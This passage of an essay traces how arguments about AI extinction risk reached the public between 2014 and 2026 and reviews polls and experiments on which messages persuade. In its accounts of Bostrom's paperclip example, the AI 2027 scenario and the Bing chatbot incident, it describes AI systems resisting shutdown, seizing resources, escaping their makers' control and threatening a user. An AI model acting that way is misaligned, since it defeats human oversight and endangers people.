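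*Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* found that people also become less generous as the number of animals in danger grows, but only if they are not environmentalists. If that holds, it would be a problem for environmental campaigners and anyone else who uses very large numbers to appeal to the general public. However, UK Fundraising's *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* reports that replications of research on giving consistently find weaker effects than the originals.

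None of this counts directly against personal-stakes framing, because Rokia was a stranger and the people who read about her had nothing to gain or lose. People who are unmoved by a stranger's story can still pay attention to a danger they face themselves.

### Stories against statistics

A story can also serve as evidence. If a farmer describes three failed harvests, a listener may pity him but may also conclude that the weather has changed. Researchers have often compared stories with statistics as evidence, and which works better again depends on the outcome measured.

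Mike Allen and Raymond Preiss pooled the early experiments in 1997 and found that statistics had a small advantage over stories. In 2015, Simon Zebregs and colleagues pooled experiments on health messages and found that statistics had more effect on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more effect on what people intended to do.

A 2020 meta-analysis by Traci Freling and colleagues complicates the advice to make things personal. It found that statistics are generally more persuasive when people are emotionally detached, but that anecdotes are more persuasive when an issue involves a severe threat, their health or them personally. The elaboration likelihood model seems to predict the reverse, and in the exam experiment the expert's anecdotes were less persuasive when the exam was near.

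Fear may explain the difference. A student can weigh arguments about an exam calmly because an exam is only a nuisance, but someone with a frightening diagnosis may remember one patient's recovery better than any survival rate. If so, advocates who make a danger both personal and terrifying will make listeners easier to sway with a single vivid case, and also easier to mislead.

In 2020, Abel Gustafson and colleagues reported that a short radio story shifted moderate and conservative Americans' views on climate change, partly by making them feel worry and compassion. In the story, a North Carolina hunter and angler described how climate change was affecting the places he loved. The speaker probably mattered as much as the story form, because conservatives might expect someone like him to be on their side. Many listeners could have dismissed the same facts coming from Al Gore.

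### What does not carry over to AI

Climate campaigners who want to make the danger seem near can point to harm that has already happened. The American version of the nearness treatment mentioned two hurricanes that had killed 232 people. People who warn that AI could end human control of the future have no comparable event to cite. They can point to lost jobs or to a system that behaved badly in a test, but these are smaller harms, and a listener can accept them without accepting the larger claim. Anyone can also check climate forecasts against measured temperatures each year.

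Climate campaigns also have a different audience from AI campaigns. American opinion on climate change has followed party lines for decades. In January 2024, Pew found that 59% of Democrats and 12% of Republicans wanted it to be a top priority for the president and Congress. People who have heard the arguments for 20 years, and know which side their friends are on, will not change their views much after five minutes of reading. The gains of two or three per cent in the 63-country test may therefore be a poor guide to the effect a message about AI could have while many people are still undecided. But those people might also split along party lines, much as readers in the nanotechnology experiment divided by their values.

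Climate campaigners also had policies to offer people they had frightened. A worried voter could support a carbon tax, a wind farm or a better bus service, and could picture all three. Campaigners against dangerous AI disagree about whether to ask for safety tests, limits on computing power or a complete ban, and few listeners could say what any of these would change in their town.

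## AI extinction arguments reach the general public, 2014–2024

In July 2014, 18 months after the Singularity Institute renamed itself and turned to mathematics, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. The book argues, as the Institute had for years, that an intelligence explosion could end in human extinction. It became a New York Times best-seller.

Bostrom had not written the book for a general audience. In the interview *Letter from Utopia*, he recalled thinking of his reader as "an earlier version of myself". He had joined the Extropians' email list in 1996, the year of Yudkowsky's pamphlet. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, Khatchadourian (2015) called the book "dense" and thought its contribution was to apply the rigour of analytic philosophy to a messy collection of ideas from the margins of academia.

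### Paperclips

The most famous part of the book is a short example in which the owners of a factory give an AI the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The AI becomes far more intelligent than people and turns the Earth, and then more and more of the universe, into paperclips.

Bostrom did not expect this to happen. The example illustrates two claims that Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book, considered important and often misunderstood:

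- The orthogonality thesis: almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at achieving goals, so there is no contradiction in a mind as clever as Einstein's that only wants to count blades of grass.
- The instrumental convergence thesis: some intermediate goals help with nearly every final goal, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources.

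If the first claim is right, a machine will not drop a silly goal just because it becomes clever. If the second is right, the machine has a reason to stop people from switching it off and to take things they need. Nobody in the story hates anybody, so the example shows listeners who expect a robot rebellion that harm can also come from indifference.

The example is easy to remember and easy to laugh at, since the listener appears in it only as raw material. Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong gave a version closer to what people want for themselves. He told a newspaper that an AI instructed to keep people safe and happy might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips".

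*Superintelligence* impressed a small and powerful audience. Bill Gates recommended it, and Elon Musk tweeted that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons and gave $10 million for safety research. Many AI researchers were unimpressed. One compared the worry to fear of overpopulation on Mars, and Khatchadourian pointed out that AI in 2015 could barely guide a robot through opening a door.

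Brundage thought that critics who pointed to clumsy robots and other failings of existing AI had missed the point, because Bostrom's claim was that the safety problem was hard enough to need decades of work in advance. This was a good answer, but it required readers to worry about machines that nobody had seen. The critics' argument has since lost most of its force. In 2014 Bostrom gave human-level AI a "fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century, and he now writes on his home page that the birth of superintelligence is "presumably not very far off".

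### Stick figures and small drones

In January 2015 Tim Urban explained the subject to a much wider audience in two long essays on his blog, Wait But Why. He drew on Kurzweil and Bostrom and illustrated the essays with stick figures.

Urban begins by imagining that you fetch a man from 1750 and show him cars, phones and the International Space Station until he dies of shock. For the man to kill someone the same way, he would have to fetch a person from before farming began. Yudkowsky had worried about causing this kind of future shock, but Urban turns it into a joke and gives the reader a part in it.

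He also replaced Bostrom's paperclip example with a story about a small company that builds Turry, a robot arm that practises handwriting a friendly note to customers. The staff connect Turry to the internet for an hour to help it improve. A month later everyone on Earth dies, and Turry goes on producing notes. The story follows Bostrom's logic but adds an office, a deadline and a decision that a reader can imagine making.

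Kurzweil had promised readers long life, and Bostrom had warned of human extinction. In his second essay, "Our Immortality or Extinction", Urban told readers that they might personally face one or the other. His essays combined abstract argument with personal stakes about as fully as anything written before ChatGPT. They were very popular, and Musk recommended them, but nobody measured what readers believed before and after.

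In November 2017, the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on dangers from powerful technology, released *Slaughterbots* with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The film, which runs under eight minutes, tells a story and leaves out the theory. A salesman demonstrates a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires an explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers then use such drones against politicians from one party and students who have shared a political video.

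The film shows victims, and its drones are no more intelligent than a phone, so it could terrify a viewer who accepts none of Good's premises about self-improving machines. But because the drones are so simple, the film concerns a different danger, in which people misuse weapons that work as intended.

The film's concrete details also gave critics specific claims to check. Paul Scharre, a former US soldier who studies autonomous weapons, objected that defences against small drones were possible and that no government was mass-producing such weapons for terrorists to obtain. The film's makers wanted a treaty banning these weapons, but governments had not agreed on one by the end of 2024. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), which summarises about 28 surveys, found autonomous weapons less salient to Americans than misinformation, automation and surveillance, though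 they might have been even less salient without the film.

### Opinion before ChatGPT

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018 for the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford and published the results in January 2019. More people supported developing AI (41%) than opposed it (22%), and 82% thought that AI or robots needed careful management.

The public expected powerful AI soon. When Zhang and Dafoe asked about machines that could do almost every economically relevant task better than the typical person, the median respondent gave a 54% chance of them by 2028. According to *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of the Center for the Governance of AI's survey report, the public's answers together implied even odds by 2026, while AI experts in an earlier survey had said 2061. The experts' definition was stricter, but their date now looks much too late.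 Wilson, an advocate of public outreach on AI risk, notes that by 2023 researchers had moved the date to 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before.

A near date did not make people treat AI as urgent, although 12% thought such machines would be "extremely bad", possibly to the point of human extinction. Each respondent also judged five of 15 global risks. According to the tables in the Center for the Governance of AI's *Topline questionnaire*, 35% thought harmful consequences of AI would be severe or catastrophic if they happened, the lowest share for any of the 15. Only 28% thought such harm at least 60% likely within ten years. Less than two years before covid, only 35% thought a rapid spread of infectious disease was that likely, so a low ranking is weak evidence of how dangerous something is.

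Zhang and Dafoe also ran an early experiment on extinction-style messages. All participants read that the United States and China were starting an AI arms race. Some then read a warning about catastrophic accidents, followed by a quotation from either Musk or Stephen Hawking. Musk said competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war. Hawking said AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, but could also do good if people managed it properly.

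Among people who read no warning, 14% opposed more spending on military AI. The figure was 20% among those who read Musk's warning about a world war and 13% among those who read Hawking's about the end of civilisation, which had no detectable effect. People may have found a world war easier to picture, but the difference could also reflect the hopeful ending of Hawking's message or the two men's reputations. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

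### A letter and a sentence

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within weeks, millions of people who had never read an essay about AI had asked it for a poem or a cover letter.

In an open letter published on 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also asked whether people should automate all jobs, including the fulfilling ones, and whether they should risk losing control of civilisation. More than 33,700 people signed the letter, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, but the companies did not stop the training.

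Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

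The sentence was short enough for people who disagreed about nearly everything else to sign it. It gave no reason to expect extinction and did not mention the reader's own life. It therefore left readers only the peripheral route to persuasion, which meant relying on who had signed.

The statement's signatories attracted coverage around the world, but Trippenbach and colleagues found little strong evidence that the statement made the public more interested in regulation.

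### Agreement without salience

In the first days of June, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,407 American adults about the statement and estimated that 59% of the population agreed with it and 26% disagreed. In July the pollster YouGov polled 1,001 voters on it for a new advocacy group, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute. The group's announcement, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, reported that 70% agreed. A survey for the UK government found lower agreement abroad, from 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea.

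Yet Rethink Priorities estimated that 68% of American adults worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. AI Impacts found that under 1% named AI as the most important political issue. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that tries to raise awareness of existential risks, had asked Americans in April to list three events that might cause human extinction within a century. About 12% mentioned AI.

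| What people did in 2023 | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence | 76% of voters | AIPI |
| Agreed with the extinction statement | 70% of voters | AIPI |
| Worried more than a little about AI in daily life | About 32% of adults | Rethink Priorities |
| Listed AI, unprompted, as a possible cause of extinction | About 12% of participants | Existential Risk Observatory |
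| Named AI as the most important political issue | Under 1% | AI Impacts |

A person can give all these answers without contradiction. The question about the statement brings up AI, mentions two dangers that people already take seriously, and asks only whether AI belongs beside them. Respondents can agree and still think a dozen other things should be global priorities. To name AI as the top issue, they have to think of it themselves and rank it above everyday concerns such as rent.

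The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute conceded, in the press release that announced the 70% figure, that AI was "less salient as a political issue than other topics" because its effects so far had been moderate.

People's estimates of the danger were also inconsistent. In June the median American put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 15%, though the most common answer was about 1%. In April, Rethink Priorities had asked about shorter periods and offered verbal answers, and 66% chose "not at all likely". AI Impacts argued that people's real estimates must be well below 15%, since they considered several other dangers greater. If so, advocates who quote the 15% figure are treating an improvised answer as a settled belief.

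The share of Americans who list AI among three likely causes of human extinction rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026, according to the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. Each survey had only about 300 respondents, so the rise between 2023 and 2024 could easily be chance, but the rise to 34% probably is not. The Observatory calls its method rough and does not consider the 34% very meaningful by itself. Voters put other issues first in the midterm polls of autumn 2026, which suggests that people can now think of the danger unprompted and still not vote on it.

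### Before and after an article

The Existential Risk Observatory also tested whether news coverage changes minds. In its first study, 500 American and Dutch adults each read an article or watched a video about AI and extinction. Otto (2023), in *Paper Summary*, reports that their average estimate of the chance of extinction from AI within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had a larger effect than articles.

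The study found a rise of nearly seven points, but it had no control group. Participants gave an estimate, saw a frightening item and immediately answered the same question again, so they could easily guess what the researchers hoped to find. The researchers did not check whether the effect lasted.

The follow-up in April 2023 tested seven items with 50 people each. The largest average rise, 11 points, came from Yudkowsky's article in Time, which called for shutting down advanced AI development everywhere. The smallest, about four points, came from another Time article and one from Fox News. Yudkowsky's article includes a passage, among the most personal in this literature, about a little girl who has lost her first tooth and may never grow up. It also states flatly that everyone will die. Only 50 people read the article, and none read a version without the passage about the girl, so nobody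 can tell which of these mattered or whether the larger rise was due to chance.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American public opinion on AI moratorium* reports that the share of the same participants who wanted a six-month pause rose from 24% to 39%. Some of the items explicitly argued for a pause, so the result is evidence about policy advocacy as much as about extinction arguments.

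Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* describes a better-designed study from an Oxford master's dissertation. Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read nothing or one of three articles explaining how AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One article focused on the danger, one on promising work to reduce it, and one moved from danger to hope.

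Of the three articles, the frightening one raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% called the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. All three articles increased support for regulation. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but its lead over the others was not statistically significant. Its readers thought regulation more likely to work and found the article more credible, which fits the health research on combining a threat with a remedy. The frightening article raised support for a pause the most.

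Johanna advises caution because the dissertation tested many outcomes without firm predictions and used only one article for each emotion. Still, the control group makes it fairly safe to conclude that a short article can change what people say about AI risk a few minutes later.

### Ten arguments and a piece about music

The articles mixed arguments with anecdotes, famous names and alarm. In September 2024 Katja Grace and Nathan Young reported an attempt to test the arguments separately. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of about 570 Americans in total, including 500 in the main poll.

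Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power. They then read one of ten short arguments for this danger, or a control argument that AI might contribute a lot to music. They rated how compelling the argument was and gave their estimate again.

In the main poll, average estimates rose by about 1.3 points among people who read a real argument. Of all participants, 20% (roughly 100 people) raised their estimate, 15% (roughly 75) lowered it and 65% did not change it. If arguments were equally likely to raise or lower estimates, a gap that large would still occur about one time in 15.

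The first poll, which listed counterarguments to each argument, had produced the opposite result. In it, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. A split this uneven would happen by chance only about once in 80 tries, so it is stronger evidence than the small rise, although Grace and Young did not randomly assign who saw counterarguments. Yudkowsky had told Hal Finney in 1996 that objections had no place in an introduction. This looks right as a prediction about persuasion, but members of the public will eventually hear the objections, and an advocate who leaves them out may only delay the drop in their estimates.

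The music text was the third least effective at raising participants' estimates, but they rated it the third most compelling. It contained no argument for danger, so a high rating cannot have meant much. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then lowered their estimate from 26% to zero.

The appeal to expert opinion did worst of the ten arguments tested, which raises doubts about the one-sentence statement's reliance on famous signatories. A reader of the results offered a good explanation. Participants were told that experts gave extinction a substantial chance, "e.g. 5%", but the average participant had started at 24%. Someone who learns that experts are less worried than she is should lower her estimate. If this explanation is right, the argument did badly because of the particular number it used, and the result is little evidence of how a list of famous signatories affects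 someone who starts near zero.

The most effective arguments were about familiar human processes getting out of hand, for instance through destructive new tools or changes too fast for people to control. Arguments about machines as a new kind of agent, such as the comparison with one species displacing another, were the next most effective. Wilson's later pilot study, with 100 people and four texts, had a similar result. A story about gradually losing control had the largest average effect on concern, and an explanation of literal goals and instrumental convergence, the reasoning behind the paperclip example, had the smallest. But the differences between Wilson's texts were not statistically significant, and Grace and Young had only about 45 people for each argument, so neither ranking is reliable enough to plan a campaign around.

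The answer format also affected the results. People who used a slider changed their estimates more often, in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. People who chose from ranges gave much lower initial estimates, perhaps because buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem normal. Grace and Young called the poll "small and scrappy" and had not checked it carefully for errors. The change of 1.3 points is hard to interpret because the answer format mattered more than the argument.

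### Eight weeks of debate

Perhaps a minute is too short for an argument to change people's minds, and a fair test would give them time to follow every step. The Forecasting Research Institute ran such a test in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed strongly about the risk from AI. The 11 sceptics were mostly "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The 11 concerned participants were specialists suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism movement.

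The sceptics and the concerned participants had to understand their disagreement and find possible events before 2030 that would change their minds. They read, wrote and argued for eight weeks, including by video call. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
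|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The concerned group's estimate was 250 times as high as the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times as high at the end. Even this change overstates the effect of debate, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so partly because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after GPT-4.

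The disagreement is hard to explain by inferential distance, because both sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so the sceptics had not missed a step. They doubted that long chains of theoretical reasoning were much use for forecasting, and they started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that humans had wiped out large mammals on most continents when they arrived.

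The two groups' estimates were closer over a longer period. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40% for the next thousand years, when the question included outcomes such as a collapse in population or well-being. Some sceptics also considered a 1% risk very high. So people who reject an advocate's estimate may still accept much of what she wants done about the risk.

The participants, however, differed from the general public. Superforecasters have a reputation for accuracy and a practised way of thinking about the future, while most people have no fixed opinion on AI to defend. The study is good evidence that people can understand an argument without being persuaded by it, but weak evidence about what an ordinary person would think after one good conversation.

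### Seeing it work

ChatGPT may have done more to change minds than any of these arguments. Brundage quotes Bengio in 2015 doubting that more computing power would lead to enormously greater intelligence, because AI research might hit a "wall" of complexity. Bengio knew the case for danger for years without acting on it. In 2023 he signed both the letter and the statement, and he has since said that using ChatGPT and thinking about his grandson's future changed his mind. Hinton also said that recent systems had persuaded him that machines smarter than people might be much closer than he had believed.

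The timing of changes in public opinion fits this too. Mentions of AI as a cause of extinction nearly doubled between December 2022 and April 2023, before the one-sentence statement was published. Worry changed little after the statement. Rethink Priorities found that 71% of adults worried at most a little in mid-April and 68% in early June, a difference that could be noise. But the pause letter, GPT-4 and heavy news coverage also came between December and April, so the rise in awareness could have come from reading about AI rather than using it.

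Experience can also make people more relaxed about AI. In 2018, 45% of Americans with computer science or programming experience supported building machines that could do almost all human work, compared with 23% of those without. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, Rethink Priorities found that 48% of adults expected AI to do more good than harm. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, knew the same systems but dismissed the danger. The sceptics in the eight-week debate, which began just after GPT-4's release, hardly changed their minds.

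Using a chatbot gives people evidence about what machines can do, and perhaps about how soon they will do more, but not about what goals a far more intelligent machine would have. Bostrom's two theses address that question. Someone who has seen a chatbot draft her tenancy agreement may be more willing to consider them than she was when robots could not open doors. An experiment could test this by giving some people free access to a good model for a few months and then presenting everyone with the same argument.

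People can also see AI behave badly. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a philosophy professor that it could blackmail him, then deleted its message. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* lists such behaviour among four likely causes of public concern, with science fiction and the media as another. The Observatory suspects that the jump to 34% in 2026 came from faster progress and a summer of heavily publicised incidents with rogue AI. Most of the people in its survey will have learned of those incidents from the news, which is less abstract than an argument but less direct than personal experience.

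## Books, scenarios and message tests about AI, 2025–2026

In April 2025, five authors published "AI 2027," a story in which an AI company loses control of its own systems within about two years. In September, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superhuman AI built by any company would kill everyone. Both reached large audiences, and researchers soon began testing which kinds of warning the public prefers.

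### A forecast written as a story

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, whose lead author was former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. OpenBrain builds AI agents that write code, puts them to work on AI research, and by late 2027 depends on agents that its staff can no longer check. The story then splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain slows down and keeps control. In the other, it continues racing against China, and in mid-2030 an AI releases biological weapons in major cities and sends drones after the few survivors.

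AI 2027 in effect added dates, computing budgets and a rival government to Good's feedback loop. It said that it aimed for accuracy and was not recommending anything, and it offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios. Most of the story takes place inside OpenBrain and the White House. It gives a year in which the reader might die, but it describes ordinary life before then only in short passages, including one about a bad job market for junior programmers.

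AI Futures Project reported that within a few weeks almost a million people had visited the website and 166,000 had watched one interview about it. Some visitors will have left after a paragraph, and nobody surveyed those who stayed.

The detail gave critics specific claims to dispute. The authors estimated that human researchers would need about a century to reach superintelligence without AI, and that AI would cut this to about a year. The programmer Steve Newman objected that a single bottleneck would make the forecast wrong. If AI could not speed up 5% of a century's work, for example, that part alone would take five years. The authors endorsed a reply from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argued that an AI better than the best human researchers could do whatever they could do. The only serious bottleneck would then be the computing power needed for experiments, and Greenblatt thought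 that better judgement about which experiments to run would greatly reduce the amount needed. Two other sceptics accepted bets.

Few members of a general audience would join that argument, and they could easily misread the title. The authors had written what they considered the most likely single course of events, and their median date for it was later. They explained the difference with three possible delays: a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest. If each has a 30% chance, none is likely enough to belong in the story. But if they are independent, the chance of at least one is

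1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 66%.

The most likely story can leave out delays even when some delay is probable. A reader who took "2027" as the authors' even-odds date would have overestimated their confidence.

The authors did not expect the public to be very alarmed either. They predicted that only 4% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in Gallup's 2027 polls, even after AI had become an expert hacker. They reasoned partly that companies would keep the most frightening abilities secret. They also pointed out that answers to Gallup's question are hard to shift. Climate change, which worries many people, had got 1% the month before.

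### A blunt book

In 1999 Yudkowsky hoped to reach the Singularity before it became a public policy issue. By 2025 he wanted governments to forbid it, which required public support. He and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025).

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

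1. Companies grow modern AI systems instead of designing them part by part. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody chooses what it ends up wanting.
2. A sufficiently intelligent AI will therefore have goals that its makers did not intend.
3. Those goals will conflict with human survival, if only because people use resources that the AI could use for something else.
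4. In such a conflict, a superhuman AI would win easily.

Conclusion: if anyone builds one with anything like present methods, everyone dies.

The step from training to unintended goals is the least familiar to newcomers, and the authors illustrate it with human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who liked sweet food, because such food contained energy. Their descendants still like sweetness, and have invented sweeteners that contain almost no energy. An AI might similarly come to want things that merely went along with good scores in training. The analogy shows that training can go wrong in this way, but not that the result must be fatal, since people who drink diet cola still care about other things their ancestors cared about.

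*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* presents theory and evidence first, then a story of extinction, and finally what it would take to survive, but it uses parables throughout the theory. The actor Stephen Fry, endorsing the book, praised the authors' "gift for analogy, metaphor and parable". The title also makes the stakes personal, since "everyone" includes the reader. In its note to customers, Barnes & Noble recommended the book to people unsure how AI would affect them, which is the newcomer's question that Yudkowsky had put fourth in his 1996 outline.

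*Book Review*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, contrasts two camps among people worried about AI. One prefers a moderate tone that keeps academics, companies and officials willing to talk. The other includes the institute, which was deliberately blunt because it thinks the public is tired of messages written for focus groups and might respond to someone who states the danger plainly. Both camps sincerely believe what they say, and each also thinks its own approach is better public relations.

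The book went on sale on 16 September 2025. It ranked seventh in combined print and e-book nonfiction and eighth in hardcover on the New York Times bestseller lists dated 5 October, according to the LessWrong thread *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. The New Yorker and the Guardian each named it one of the best books of the year. Yudkowsky and Soares's website lists coverage by outlets as different as AARP, which serves older Americans, and War Room, Steve Bannon's political show.

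A bestseller rank measures a book's sales relative to other books that week, not the number of copies sold. One person in the LessWrong thread noticed that the book had few Amazon reviews and wondered what the rank implied. Another wrote that a large part of the community had "tried really hard" to get it onto the list. Some of the sales came from people who already agreed, so the rank is better evidence that the book had an organised following than that it persuaded new people.

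### An evening at Harvard

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, measured how the book's argument affected one audience's views. On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections he had collected from colleagues and AI safety researchers. One objection was that language models may understand human goals better than earlier kinds of AI would have, because they learn from human writing. The audience then had another 13 minutes for questions.

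About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed matching surveys before and after. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. Respondents chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares used the middle of each range to calculate averages. A move from "40–60%" to "60–80%" therefore counted as a rise of 20 points, even if the person's estimate had only gone from 58% to 62%.

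The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 moved up, 6 moved down and 54 stayed in the same range.

| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

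(One other person had heard nothing at all.)

This effect is much larger than in the 2024 poll of short written arguments, where estimates rose by about 1.3 points. The four groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers did not move further just because they began lower. The people who already knew the argument mostly kept their original estimates, much like the forecasters who debated AI risk for eight weeks.

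The pattern among newcomers rests on only 15 people, though, of whom nine moved up and none moved down. Kestin and Soares report that these data are 512 times more likely if people tend to move up than if both directions are equally likely. The figure matches the odds of a coin toss, since nine tosses all come up heads one time in 512. This makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it is less informative about how often newcomers move down. Even if one in ten normally did, a group of 15 would contain none about one time in five.

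The main worry is how unusual the audience was, not chance. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book that predicts everyone's death, and their average estimate of the risk was already 50% before Soares spoke. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. People who already hold these views may be unusually receptive to further arguments for them.

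Respondents may also have felt some pressure to agree, because they answered the same questions before and after an hour-long talk on why the number should be high. The survey was anonymous, which reduces that concern. Another 40 people completed only the first survey, and some of them may have left unimpressed. There was no comparison group and no later survey. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study, which is a reason to want an independent replication. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection and the social pressure.

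Newcomers also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares read this as a sign that people updated their beliefs. It could equally be a sign that a fluent speaker made a hard question feel settled, since people who relied on Soares's expertise would also leave more confident. Repeating the evening with weak arguments, like those in the weak recording from the 1981 exam experiment, could distinguish the two explanations.

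Even a three-minute text can raise concern about AI, by readers' own account. Wilson gave people an explainer based on a comparison by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a child inherits a huge company and must hire an adult to run it but can't tell honest candidates from flatterers. Afterwards, 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. This figure may overstate the effect, because people asked how much an article changed their mind may feel it is slightly rude to answer "not at all".

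The Harvard talk was largely theory-first, and interested people moved towards its conclusion. That result is enough for an organisation looking for recruits, but it doesn't show how the talk would affect people who never considered going.

### Eighteen messages, four at a time

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to reach those people. They believed that governments would not regulate AI seriously until voters demanded it, and that warnings of extinction had failed to produce that demand. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They kept the messages similar in length and weighted the results to match the population.

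They used a polling method called maximum difference scaling. Each screen showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most compelling and the least compelling. The aim was to find out which would make people likeliest to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. Everyone completed 15 screens, so each person saw each message about

15 × 4 ÷ 18 ≈ 3.3 times.

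Across the whole sample, each message therefore appeared about 3,500 times. In the simplest form of scoring, the number of "least" choices comes off the number of "most" choices, and the result is divided by the number of appearances. Suppose people picked a message as most compelling 1,200 times and as least compelling 500 times. Its score would be

(1,200 − 500) ÷ 3,500 = 0.20.

If everybody chose at random, each message would win a quarter of its screens and lose a quarter, and would score zero.

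Respondents had to choose between messages, which has an advantage over asking them to rate each one. Raters can approve of everything, even the text about music in the 2024 poll.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health or existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk came last. Theme mattered more than style. Among the messages about jobs and children, those that stated a risk did better than those that appealed to what other people thought or told an emotional story.

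In Trippenbach and colleagues' breakdown, existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Their summary that it came last in every group is therefore slightly too strong.

A message can score low and still persuade many people, because the scores are relative. Every screen produces one winner and one loser, so the scores of the 18 messages must average zero and some theme must come last. If a message about jobs would get 40% of readers to sign a petition and one about extinction would get 35%, most people might still pick jobs whenever the two appeared together, and the extinction message would look like a failure. Outside a survey, people rarely see a warning about AI beside three competing ones, and this method cannot measure the effect of a message seen alone.

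The survey also didn't measure beliefs before and after respondents saw the messages, so it can't show that any message changed someone's mind. Respondents didn't sign or send anything. They predicted which message would be most likely to make them act, and they may have been reporting which problem they already considered most important.

With only three messages per theme, one bad message can change the ranking. In one mental health message, the speaker had found AI a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. People disliked this message so much that it lowered the whole theme's score, while the other two averaged about zero. Perhaps the three messages about existential risk were poor examples too. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that 18 messages are a small sample of what a campaigner might say.

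The test doesn't isolate the effect of personal stakes. Job loss is closer to the listener than extinction, but it is also more familiar, more believable and more often in the news. One result also suggests a motive other than self-interest. People aged 65 and over responded most strongly to the messages about jobs and children, although most of them have retired and their children have grown up. They may have been thinking of their families, which is still a personal stake in the broad sense, rather than fearing the loss of their own salaries.

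The team's focus groups raised another doubt about the winning theme. Although people chose it as the most compelling, it may lead them to retrain instead of taking political action. They cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own work with politics. They tended to see retraining or making themselves harder to replace as their own responsibility.

### Three explanations for last place

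Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail. They acknowledge that they inferred these from research in other fields and had no direct experiments on AI.

People often avoid thinking about their own deaths. According to terror management theory, reminders of death cause anxiety, and people respond by defending their self-esteem and their worldview. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that a title like "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" triggers these defences, and that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with existential risk.

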